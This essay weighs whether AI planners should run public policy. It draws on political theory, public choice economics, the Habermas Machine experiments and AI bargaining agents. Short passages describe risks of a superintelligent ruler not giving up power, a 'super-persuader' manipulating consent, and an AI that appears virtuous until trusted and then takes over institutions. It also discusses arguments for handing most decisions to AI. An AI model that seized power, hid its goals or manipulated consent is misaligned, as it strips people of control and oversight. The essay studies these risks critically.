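Rost doubts that the social pressure on a human ruler to give up power would work on a superintelligent system. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months to deal with a military emergency. He won within sixteen days and resigned. He could perhaps have stayed, but he lived among people who expected him to go and could have punished him for refusing.

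The failures Rost considers repairable are familiar problems of government. A planner that manages the road charge well will tend to acquire more work, and Rost suggests a remedy for each way this can happen. The council may choose to give it the bus timetable, so a constitution could make further delegation difficult. A snowstorm may push it into running the ambulances, so emergency rules could be written in advance. Parking may prove inseparable from traffic, so an independent body could settle where the planner's job ends. To avoid depending on one system, a government could use several planners with different objectives that check each other.

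His most original claim is that the safeguards of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because all three depend on a council's ability to evaluate the planner's work. Without that ability, the council cannot judge the planner's reasons, tell whether a bad result came from a bad plan or bad luck, or know when to object. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who understand inflation.

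One might object that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a ruler that nobody understands was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that the tests can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. This is a fair answer, but he also treats failing any one test as enough to make a proposal inadequate, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully pass all six. His comparison of why institutions fail is therefore more useful than his count of how many tests the planner fails.

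### Would people never understand it?

The failure of public reason depends on a premise that Rost does not prove, that a superintelligent planner would be incomprehensible to humans. He distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose developer kept its workings a trade secret, as long as the judges received warnings about its limits. COMPAS was only opaque, since anyone could have understood it if the company had published it. Rost expects a superintelligent planner to be incomprehensible because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that humans can follow.

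This does not follow if the planners' advantage comes from speed, memory and search. When a system compares a million road-pricing schemes, each comparison may be one that a traffic engineer could do in an afternoon. The difficulty is then the number of steps, which people have ways of handling. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. That was too many for anyone to work through by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy. In 2005 a separate proof-checking program confirmed the result. People understand the rules that the checker applies, even though nobody can hold the whole proof in their head.

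Policies don't come with proofs, so the comparison is only partly apt. A better reason for doubt is that public reason concerns the reasons a ruler offers, which can be simpler than the process that found them. People can judge whether the arguments in a judge's ruling are sound without following what happens in her brain. They could assess a planner's explanation in the same way, provided they could check its factual claims. The rules would also have to be fairly simple, since drivers cannot comply with a charge they don't understand.

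Rost's side has two serious replies. The first is that some plans may have no short explanation because they depend on thousands of small effects. Even the tax schedules in the AI Economist's toy world were too complicated to explain intuitively. The second is that a convincing explanation might be false. Bostrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Citizens would then feel that they understood and agreed, but neither feeling would mean much. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had their own qualified AI adviser.

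So people may never be able to understand some of an AI planner's policies, but this is unproven and probably won't be true of every policy. Rost accepts that if the problem is opacity, the failure of public reason would be an engineering problem. A government could also refuse any plan without a checkable explanation. It would sometimes reject the best plan, and how much worse the results would be is unknown. Where no explanation is possible, Rost suggests limiting the planner to areas where people can judge it by results.

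### The case for handing over

Defenders of AI rule can reply that these tests compare a planner with democracy as philosophers describe it. Arandjelović, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, thinks actual democracies quickly become oligarchies in which a few rich people control the opinions of the many. In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović argues that researchers should look for peaceful ways to replace democracy, and that the aim should be "rule for the people" instead of rule by them. Nobody wants a popular vote on which medicines are safe, although medicines affect everyone. Children can't vote, but their lives don't matter any less.

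Arandjelović's medicine example supports delegating technical work more than it supports abolishing elections, because experts approve drugs under laws that elected politicians wrote and can change. Children are also a special case, because they grow up and get the vote. His complaint about oligarchy is serious, but a planner owned by one of the oligarchs would make oligarchy worse. He favours a mixed constitution rather than a single ruler, with popular votes in some areas, expert bodies in others and perhaps randomly chosen citizens elsewhere. He also denies that science can answer questions such as how much to spend on safer buildings, so he would want rulers trained in philosophy as well as statistics.

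Bostrom and colleagues explain why the qualities that defenders of AI rule emphasise might matter more during a transition to superintelligence, though they do not call for AI rule themselves. Customary assumptions might stop applying, which would make wisdom, the ability to get the most important things roughly right, especially valuable. Leaders who could not follow a technical argument would be at a disadvantage. Governments might also have to agree on worldwide rules much faster than they now negotiate treaties. An AI planner would be one way to meet these demands. As another way to deal with the problem of speed, Bostrom and colleagues mention slowing down AI development so that ordinary politics can keep up.

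The boldest proposal is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, though it gives his personal view. He wants AI systems to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. He thinks they should study moral questions and change their minds when they find better arguments, rather than follow present-day human values for ever, since every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too.

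He would hand over power only after strong evidence that the systems were not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems would also need stable preferences, skill in philosophy, great intelligence and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. Several AI systems from different developers might have to agree before acting, which would make it harder for one company to take control.

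He answers the charge of disenfranchisement partly by appealing to numbers. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and thinks humans might treat them cruelly. If AI rule would help billions of digital minds for every human who lost political influence, he thinks the loss would be worth it. This argument assumes that digital minds can suffer or flourish, that they will exist in enormous numbers, and that AI rulers would treat them better than humans would. None of these assumptions is established, and the argument has little bearing on whether a city should let an AI planner set its road charge.

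Adelstein also argues that people already hand over power when they elect representatives. But voters can remove representatives, and their lives are similar enough for voters to recognise many kinds of bad behaviour. One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter objected that whoever can rewrite an AI system's mind could make it virtuous, wait for society to trust it, and then take control of every institution at once. Adelstein replied that he supports a handover only to systems that really are virtuous. Even so, society would have to know that nobody could still change those systems.

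It would also have to know that the systems were good at moral reasoning. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI system is better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about many of the questions he most wants answered, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. A system that agrees with us isn't necessarily wiser than we are, and if it disagrees, we need some way to tell an insight from a mistake. One test would be to train a system only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. Success would show that it could reject some of the moral errors in its training texts, but we would be judging it by a conclusion that people reached without its help.

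## Is policy technical problem-solving or negotiated power?

Many political scientists see policy as negotiated power, in which groups bargain and the terms depend on how much trouble each can cause. Most arguments for and against AI rule rest on the assumption that someone works out the right policy and then carries it out, which these political scientists think seldom happens. If they are right, a road charge designed by an AI planner would be one more proposal to bargain over.

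Lasswell's seven functions make policy look like an orderly procedure, but he also gave this rival view its best-known slogan, the title of his 1936 book *Politics: Who Gets What, When, How*.

### Policy as bargaining

Lindblom's 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" attacked the textbook picture of an official who ranks all the relevant values, lists every option and picks the best. Officials who discover what they want only as they go along can't do this, so they judge a policy by whether enough people accept it.

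People can support the same policy for different reasons. In Lindblom's example, American liberals wanted to expand old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to expand it so that unions would stop demanding private pensions. An AI planner that first asked Congress for its objective would have got no agreed answer, even though Congress could agree on the policy.

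Lindblom also thought bargaining brought out information. If nearly every interest has a group or office watching over it, a harm that one office overlooks will be another's main complaint. But some people have no such group or office, and Lindblom later argued that business had a privileged position in politics.

In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called problems such as poverty and street crime "wicked", meaning that people disagree about what the problem is and that each description implies a remedy. Traffic congestion is an example. If the problem is too many cars, the remedy is to charge drivers. If it is too few buses, the city should buy more, and if people live too far from their jobs, it should allow more flats in the centre. No test can show that such a problem is finally solved, and a city that builds the wrong motorway can't easily remove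 it.

Evidence can settle some policy disputes. Suppose traffic counts show that a third of the cars at eight in the morning belong to parents taking children to school. A planner could use those counts to show that anyone who blamed lorries was wrong. But counting more cars would not settle whether the remedy should be school buses or a charge on parents.

Public choice theory applies the assumptions of economics to politics. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who founded the field with *The Calculus of Consent* in 1962, assumed that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests in public life much as they do when they buy and sell. In 1965, Mancur Olson explained that small groups often beat large ones because each member has a lot at stake, so the members organise. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus want larger budgets, though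 later tests of his theory gave mixed results.

American sugar policy fits Olson's account well. The government limits imports, which keeps the domestic price of sugar above the world price. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that this costs consumers $2.5–3.5 billion a year. That is only about $7–10 per person, too little to change many votes. Most of the benefit goes to a few thousand farms and the companies that process their crops, and they lobby hard to keep it. Economists have published such estimates for decades. Congress already knows roughly what the policy costs, so a better estimate from an AI planner would probably change little.

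### Policy as problem-solving

Some policies have helped almost everyone once someone knew how to carry them out. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the standard method was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. In eastern Nigeria, a team under the American doctor William Foege had run short of vaccine, so it looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreak ended although most people in the area were unvaccinated. Other countries adopted the method, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

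Foege's team found a method that used less vaccine and worked better, without having to win a struggle over who gets what. Even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the campaign during the Cold War. A planner that regularly found such methods would be very valuable. But a smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796, and rich countries had mostly eliminated the disease at home long before they helped poor countries do the same. The wait for better methods explains only part of that delay.

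Auctions for radio frequencies show how much a detail of design can matter. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by sealed bids. The highest bidder won each licence but paid the second-highest bid. The government set no minimum price, and some licences attracted very few serious bids. One firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. In 1994 the United States used a design by several economists, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson. Bidding stayed open on all the licences until nobody wanted to raise any bid, so a company that needed neighbouring regions could change its plans as prices rose. Governments around the world copied the design.

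Here too, the technical work took much less time than the politics. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling radio frequencies, and a member of the Federal Communications Commission asked him whether it was all a big joke. Congress permitted auctions in 1993, and the commission held its first one within a year. Broadcasters, who had received valuable licences almost free, had little reason to want a change during those 34 years.

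Policy doesn't always reflect the strength of lobbies. Congress opened American airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although large trucking companies and their union profited from the old rules and fought to keep them. The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave much of the credit to economists, whose studies had convinced politicians in both parties that the rules raised prices. High inflation also helped, because politicians needed something to offer consumers. The case gives defenders of AI planning a reason to hope that better evidence would overcome lobbying more often.

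### A deal that nobody can enforce

If a reform makes a country richer, the winners could pay the losers and still come out ahead. Coase argued that people will reach such deals when nothing obstructs bargaining, so it is puzzling that powerful people block these reforms instead of asking for a share.

Suppose a bakery's machine earns it £100 a week, but the noise costs the doctor next door £150 a week in lost patients. If the law allows the noise, the doctor can pay the bakery £120 a week to switch the machine off, and both gain. If the law protects the doctor, the bakery will offer at most £100 a week for permission to run it, and the doctor will refuse. The machine stops in both cases, and the law only affects whether the doctor has to pay. The Coase theorem generalises this by saying that if rights are clear and people can bargain and enforce their deals at no cost, they will reach an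 efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Bargaining always has some cost, though some writers hope that AI agents will make it much cheaper.

If a political version of the Coase theorem held, societies would end up with efficient policies whoever held power, because rulers and citizens can bargain too. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains why they often don't. Suppose a ruler receives 4 units of income and the citizens receive 6. A reform, such as independent courts and open markets, would raise the total from 10 to 16 but take away the ruler's power to tax at will.

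| | Ruler | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reform, no payment | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Reform, then citizens pay 5 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Citizens pay 5, then no reform | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Any payment between 3 and 9 would leave both sides better off than they are now, and a payment of 5 would give the ruler 6 and the citizens 10. But once the reform has passed, nobody can make the citizens pay. They would do better to keep all 15, and the ruler expects this, so she blocks the reform. Paying her the 5 in advance doesn't work either, because she would then get 9 if she blocked the reform and only 6 if she allowed it.

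This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help everyone fails because one side can't be held to its promise later. Parties to an ordinary contract can go to court, but a ruler who controls the courts can ignore their rulings, and citizens who take power can change the law. Armed conflicts can begin the same way, when a group that expects to become weaker fights now because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous later.

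The ruler already believes the reform would raise the total to 16, so a superhuman planner could not win her over with a more accurate forecast. A cleverer plan that raised the total to 20 would also fail if it left her with 1. The planner might find a reform that left her with at least 4 without any later payment, but this may be impossible when the growth depends on taking away her power. Francis I of Austria reportedly turned down a railway plan because he feared it would bring revolution, and better figures on freight would not have reassured him.

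An enforceable promise would solve the problem. In a laboratory test of the argument, *The Political Coase Theorem* found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when some players could commit more than others, and when committing meant giving up political power. Laboratory players risk much less than a ruler who might go to prison after losing office, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic than for what dictators will do.

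When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slave owners to accept the change. The owners had many allies in Parliament, which agreed to give them £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending. They could trust the promise because the state had the tax revenue and credit to keep it. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners for several more years. Bargains like this compensate powerful people for their ability to block a reform, whether or not they deserve anything.

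### Ignorance or conflict?

Acemoglu contrasts this kind of conflict with another explanation for bad policy, that leaders are sincerely mistaken about what works. AI planners could do much more about mistakes than about conflicts of interest. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether opponents of a policy would change their minds if they believed the forecast of its effects.

Stockholm came close to running this test in 2006, when it charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months. Traffic across the centre's boundary fell by about a fifth. About a third of residents had supported the charge just before the trial, but in a referendum that September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. Many had apparently expected the charge to fail, although some may just have got used to it.

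Most of the suburbs that held their own votes rejected the charge, since their residents paid it without getting the quieter streets. The national government had wanted to spend the revenue on better public transport. A new government kept the charge but decided to spend the money on roads, including a bypass that suburban drivers would use. So the city needed traffic engineers to design the charge, a trial to convince its residents, and a political deal to make it last.

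Historians can disagree about whether even a single clause of a law reflects technical problem-solving or negotiated power. American old-age insurance was partly a technical achievement. Punch cards helped the Social Security Administration register 26 million workers in its first four months, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). But the 1935 law left out farm and domestic workers, which excluded roughly two-thirds of Black workers. The historian Ira Katznelson blames southern Democrats, who wanted to protect the racial order and the cheap labour it gave them. Larry DeWitt, a historian at the agency, points to the Treasury's warning that it could hardly collect the tax from so many small farms and households.

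A better planner could have solved the Treasury's problem. That would have brought millions more workers into the scheme if DeWitt is right, but if Katznelson is right, the southern Democrats would probably have found another reason to exclude them.

### Sound advice that shifts power

A government can also accept good technical advice and end up worse off. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) argue in *Economics versus Politics* that economists often overlook how correcting a market failure will change who holds power. Their main example is a trade union that uses its control over the supply of labour to raise its members' wages. Many economists would advise the government to limit this control because it keeps other people out of work or raises prices.

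But higher wages are one of the main reasons people join unions. If a union can't deliver them, it loses members, and with them the money and votes it brings to politics. Unions helped create democracy in much of western Europe, and they founded or funded parties such as Britain's Labour Party, which balanced the influence of business. If unions weaken, employers might win policies that cost the country more than the unions did.

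Acemoglu and Robinson set this out in a model with two periods. The government chooses a policy in the first period, and whoever has political power then determines the policy in the second. In words, the total effect of a small reform is

direct effect + (shift in power × change in later policy per unit of power × effect of that change on welfare)

Suppose that limiting the union directly raises national income by 2 but moves 10 points of political influence from workers to employers. If each point leads to later policies that reduce national income by 0.3, the political loss is 3, and the reform leaves the country worse off by 1. If the reform doesn't affect power, or power doesn't affect later policy, this political loss is zero and economists can ignore politics.

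Acemoglu and Robinson suggest scrutinizing most closely the reforms that strengthen already dominant groups. They also describe how a reform can fail by eroding the support a government needs to survive. Ghana's experience fits this. In December 1971, Prime Minister Kofi Busia sharply devalued a currency that most economists thought was overvalued. Imported goods became much more expensive, and within three weeks the army had overthrown him. The officers had other grievances, including cuts to their own benefits, but they soon reversed much of the devaluation.

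Acemoglu and Robinson describe their mechanisms as mainly illustrative, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the 0.3 in the example. This makes the argument easy to abuse, since any cartel could claim to be a vital counterweight. The argument also doesn't imply that governments should leave every union alone. A government could limit a union's control over wages and protect its political role in another way, such as by giving workers seats on company boards.

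A superhuman planner might predict the political effects of a reform much better than economists can, but this would make its job far more political. If a council told it to maximise welfare over 30 years, it would have reason to consider how strong the unions, the newspapers and the opposition ought to be. Its advice may backfire if it ignores power, but taking power into account requires it to favour some groups over others.

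### Whose preferences count?

The best-known attempt to measure who gets their way in American policy is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

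Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. After they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Journalists reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, though the study didn't use that word for the country.

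The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Affluent and average citizens mostly want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups were on the same side in about 90% of the cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted in 53% and average citizens in 47%. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the statistical method could make average citizens look powerless even when they had real influence. All the measures of opinion together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

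Gilens replied that counting majorities treats a narrow disagreement like a wide one. His earlier work had found that when the affluent and the middle were far apart, policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle. He and Page also argued that citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too are not really in control. The affluent therefore seem to have more influence than other people, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the data end in 2002.

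An AI planner that learns from past decisions could favour the rich without being told to. A council might ask it for a policy that is both good and likely to pass. If governments have mostly passed what affluent people wanted, the planner would learn to treat affluent people's objections as fixed limits on what can pass and everyone else's as problems to work around.

### More capacity, old incentives

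In a 2026 exchange, Nick Caputo and James Broughel discussed whether AI can improve government without changing whose interests it serves. In his essay "AGI's Bureaucratic Future", Caputo described bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and argued that AI could improve each of these functions.

In a law article of the same year, Caputo argues that governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated problems, but that courts, legislators and the public then can't follow what the experts do. John Paul Stevens, a Supreme Court justice, once admitted, "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". Courts have tried to keep control by requiring agencies to follow procedures and give reasons, and the procedures have multiplied. A recent change to a single number, the US limit on fine-particle pollution, took three years, drew 700,000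 comments and needed a 200-page introduction. Caputo thinks AI could make agencies more capable and also translate their work for the people who oversee them.

Broughel replies that Caputo has described what agencies could produce but not what the people who run them want. He thinks the process the public sees is largely a formality and the important choices happen elsewhere. AI could give officials better-written justifications for decisions they had already made. Large companies could also use it to bury an agency in technical material, a tactic that already makes it expensive for anyone else to take part. Unless institutions also change, Broughel expects government to become much more active but no more effective.

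Officials' stated reasons sometimes differ from their real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation that it was adding a citizenship question to the US census because it needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start and then looked for a department to request it. Emails and testimony from outside the official record helped to reveal this, so an AI system that had read only that record might well have missed it.

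In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies could put on "scrutability theater", using AI to look open while working much as before. But he thinks advanced AI might change their incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee decisions directly. He calls the outcome an open question and agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary. One reform in his law article would reward agencies for allowing such checks by having courts defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited it against set standards.

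Caputo's reply is strongest where an overseer can catch a false reason without knowing the true one. Suppose an official exempts one street from the road charge because a friend of the mayor owns a car park there, but writes that the street needs deliveries. An opposition councillor could use an AI system to compare deliveries on every street in the city in an afternoon. If it found eleven streets with more deliveries and no exemption, the official would have to explain herself. She might be more careful if she expected similar checks on everything she signed.

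But overseers have interests too. The councillor wants to embarrass the mayor, so she will look for this exemption but may ignore one that helps her own supporters. If both parties take money from the same property developers, neither has much reason to look. Journalists and residents could run the comparison instead if they can get the data.

Agency heads also have to please whoever can dismiss them. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo notes that this makes it clearer who is responsible for what an agency does. It also means that an agency head may lose her job for publishing an accurate but unwelcome forecast from an AI system.

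## Which parts of a coordination problem can AI solve?

Groups that fight over a policy could often also gain from an agreement. Suppose ten boats fish the same bay, and each can go out up to seven days a week. A day at sea earns a boat £800 after costs, minus £10 times the total number of days the ten boats fish that week, because more fishing makes the fish scarcer.

| | Days fished by the fleet | Weekly profit per boat |
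|---|---|---|
| Every boat fishes 7 days | 70 | £700 |
| Every boat fishes 4 days | 40 | £1,600 |
| Nine boats fish 4 days, one fishes 7 | 43 | £1,480 for the nine, £2,590 for the one |

The fleet as a whole does best when each boat fishes four days. But whatever the others do, each captain earns more by going out all seven. To get to four days, the crews have to deal with six things:

1. finding options that leave everyone better off
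2. learning what people want
3. keeping the cost of bargaining down
4. monitoring and enforcing promises
5. dividing the gains
6. choosing between conflicting values, such as incomes and wildlife

AI can help with all six. Some of the obstacles, however, would remain even if everyone involved were perfectly intelligent.

### Finding options that help everyone

A four-day week is only one way to save the fish. The crews could also use nets with wider mesh, close the spawning ground in spring, or take turns at the best spots. An AI planner with a good model of the bay could test thousands of combinations and discard those that leave any crew worse off.

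People can find such schemes themselves, but it may take years. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best places to set their nets. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how they worked out a rotation over about a decade. They listed the good sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved along by one site every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. An AI planner might have suggested this in an afternoon, but only if somebody had told it where the sites were and how the fish moved along the coast.

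AI could also look for trades that cover several issues. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that when two sides split a single resource, one can gain only what the other loses, while bargaining over several resources can help both. Suppose two villages share a winter season and an inner bay. The eastern village values the season at 70 and the bay at 30, and the western village values them the other way round. If they split both equally, each gets 50. If the eastern village takes the whole season and the western village takes the whole bay, each gets 70.

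Sometimes no such option exists. If the fish stock can recover only after a five-year closure, a captain who retires in two years will be worse off unless someone compensates him.

### Learning what people want

The trade between the villages works only if they know what each of them values. The best-known AI system for drawing out people's views and finding common ground is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

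Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election and showed the group the top statements. The members, who never spoke to each other directly, ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and received revised versions.

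The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, and gave that person some training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length.

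In three sets of groups, people preferred the statements revised after criticism to the originals 64–68% of the time. The discussions reduced disagreement. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. But people also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

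One worry is that any such system might favor the majority's opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Opinions in the assembly shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including those on prisons and the minimum wage, but did not change on Brexit. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 of the study's participants as a representative sample, but most came from an online recruitment platform.

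A fishing village could use such a system to turn a hundred private complaints into a draft agreement. But people in the experiments had little reason to lie, whereas a captain who expects the draft to determine his quota might exaggerate his debts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system is built on the assumption that opinions are sincere, and that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. They also do not settle who should train and run the system.

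They also expect difficulty with large groups, because the statement most people will endorse may be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. Residents could check the statement at each level, so they would not have to trust a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

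Even writing an opinion takes time, so some researchers have had AI do that too. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions on their behalf. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the opinions came partly from the language model instead of the users.

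Users can correct their agents, yet only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that statements agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, while specific ones lost support. For example, "We want fish for our grandchildren" would probably please every captain in the bay, but they couldn't use it to decide who stays in port on Friday.

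Critics object to the aim as well as the method. Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for publicity, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper report. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design gives people a secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) want democracy to rely more on mass politics and collective organisations than on small, well-designed discussions. On this view, deckhands in the bay might achieve more by forming a union than by each writing a paragraph to a mediator.

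The criticism is strongest if the machine's statement replaces argument between the people concerned, and weaker if it is only a draft for them to argue about, which is how Tessler and colleagues now describe its role.

### The cost of bargaining

Ten boats form 45 pairs, and a hundred boats form 4,950. So even people who know what they want may give up on a deal because of its transaction costs, which are the time and money it takes to find the other parties, negotiate with them and enforce the result.

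Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), proposes that AI could nearly eliminate these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them all day. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma would set a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A truck's agent would either pay or take another route, and a neighbour in labour could drive through for free. In the bay, a crew with a broken engine could sell its Thursday slot to another crew within seconds.

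Krier also expects agents to help people who are now too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price at once. He would give poor people vouchers for agents, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike a phone, an agent is less useful for haggling when the other side has a better one.

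Nick Caputo and Broughel both reject the idea that countless private deals could replace shared formal rules. To see why, suppose two captains in the fishery agree to stay in port for one day a week each. The fleet now fishes 68 days, and the two captains each earn £720 instead of £700, but the eight who promised nothing each earn £840. Every captain would therefore rather others made the deal, and faster agents don't change that.

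*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same difficulty among firms that automate jobs. In the paper's model, each firm gains by automating more than is best for the firms as a group, even when negotiation costs nothing. A rule that binds all ten boats avoids the problem because nobody can opt out. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* likewise suggests using taxes to fund things that many people value, and warns against splitting government into many small units.

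Private bargaining can also go on without reaching a final deal. Suppose any two of three boats can work a large net that brings in £900, and adding the third boat brings in nothing more. Two captains agree to take £450 each. The third captain offers one of them £500 to switch and keeps £400. The captain left out then offers the third £450, and so on. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) calls this "endless recontracting", but adds that Coase did not think such examples undermined his practical point. AI agents could make each new offer in a millisecond, but they would still need a rule about when a deal is final.

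Some bargaining costs exist because people want them. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that transaction costs can stay high even between a few people who can easily communicate. They call such costs voluntary. One of Krier's readers pointed out that costs can also be useful, because taking the trouble to negotiate shows that someone cares about the result.

Krier accepts more of the case for rules than his critics suggest. He wants the state to define rights, enforce contracts and ban catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens, which he thinks nobody should be able to pay for. He also admits that constantly renegotiating property rights would discourage investment. The most convincing version of his proposal therefore sets a shared limit and lets people bargain within it. The village could limit the fleet to 40 boat-days a week, give each boat four of them, and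 let AI agents trade them. This needs no new theory, because New Zealand has used tradable catch quotas since 1986.

Someone would still have to decide who gets the days at the start. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, because it affects who ends up rich. If the ten captains receive the days free, a young deckhand who wants her own boat has to buy days from one of them. If the village owns the days, the captains have to rent them.

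There is little evidence yet about how AI agents would bargain on behalf of real people. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* notes that most experiments on cooperation between agents have taken place in artificial settings, and announces a large live experiment at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in California.

### Monitoring and enforcing promises

Once the crews have agreed on four days each, any captain can still gain £990 a week by secretly fishing seven. A fine deters him if the fine multiplied by his chance of getting caught is more than £990. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed £9,900, which might bankrupt a small crew. If a monitoring system catches nine in ten, anything above £1,100 is enough. Better detection can therefore make the crews' promises believable without harsh punishments.

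AI already helps monitor fishing at sea. In 2024, Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and compared their locations with broadcast positions. About three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many were legal, since not every country requires vessels to broadcast their positions, but governments now have a better idea of where to look for illegal fishing.

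Finding a violation does not stop it. In 2020 Jaeyoon Park and colleagues used satellites to show that more than 700 vessels of Chinese origin had fished in North Korean waters in 2018, although UN sanctions banned North Korea from selling fishing rights. The researchers could publish this, but only governments could detain a boat or fine its owner. A government that profits from the fishing may prefer to do nothing, and more accurate satellite images don't solve this same commitment problem.

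A monitoring system can also make mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 boats cheat, and the system catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest crews. It will flag about five cheats and five honest crews. A court or a committee of fishers would have to check each case, which takes time and gives some power to whoever controls the evidence.

Krier suggests automating enforcement by having people pay deposits. Each captain could leave £1,500 with a neutral party, and software would pay it to the other crews if he broke the agreement. This could work well among ten boats in one country, where a court can settle disputes. Governments are harder to bind, because they can seize the deposit or switch off the tracker. Krier recognises this and hopes that public records and automated audits will make breaking a promise more damaging for a government.

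AI agents could also make binding contracts with one another. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested language-model agents that negotiated their own contracts in a bargaining task, and found that the agents did badly in asymmetric settings. A fishery with one large trawler and nine small boats might be such a setting.

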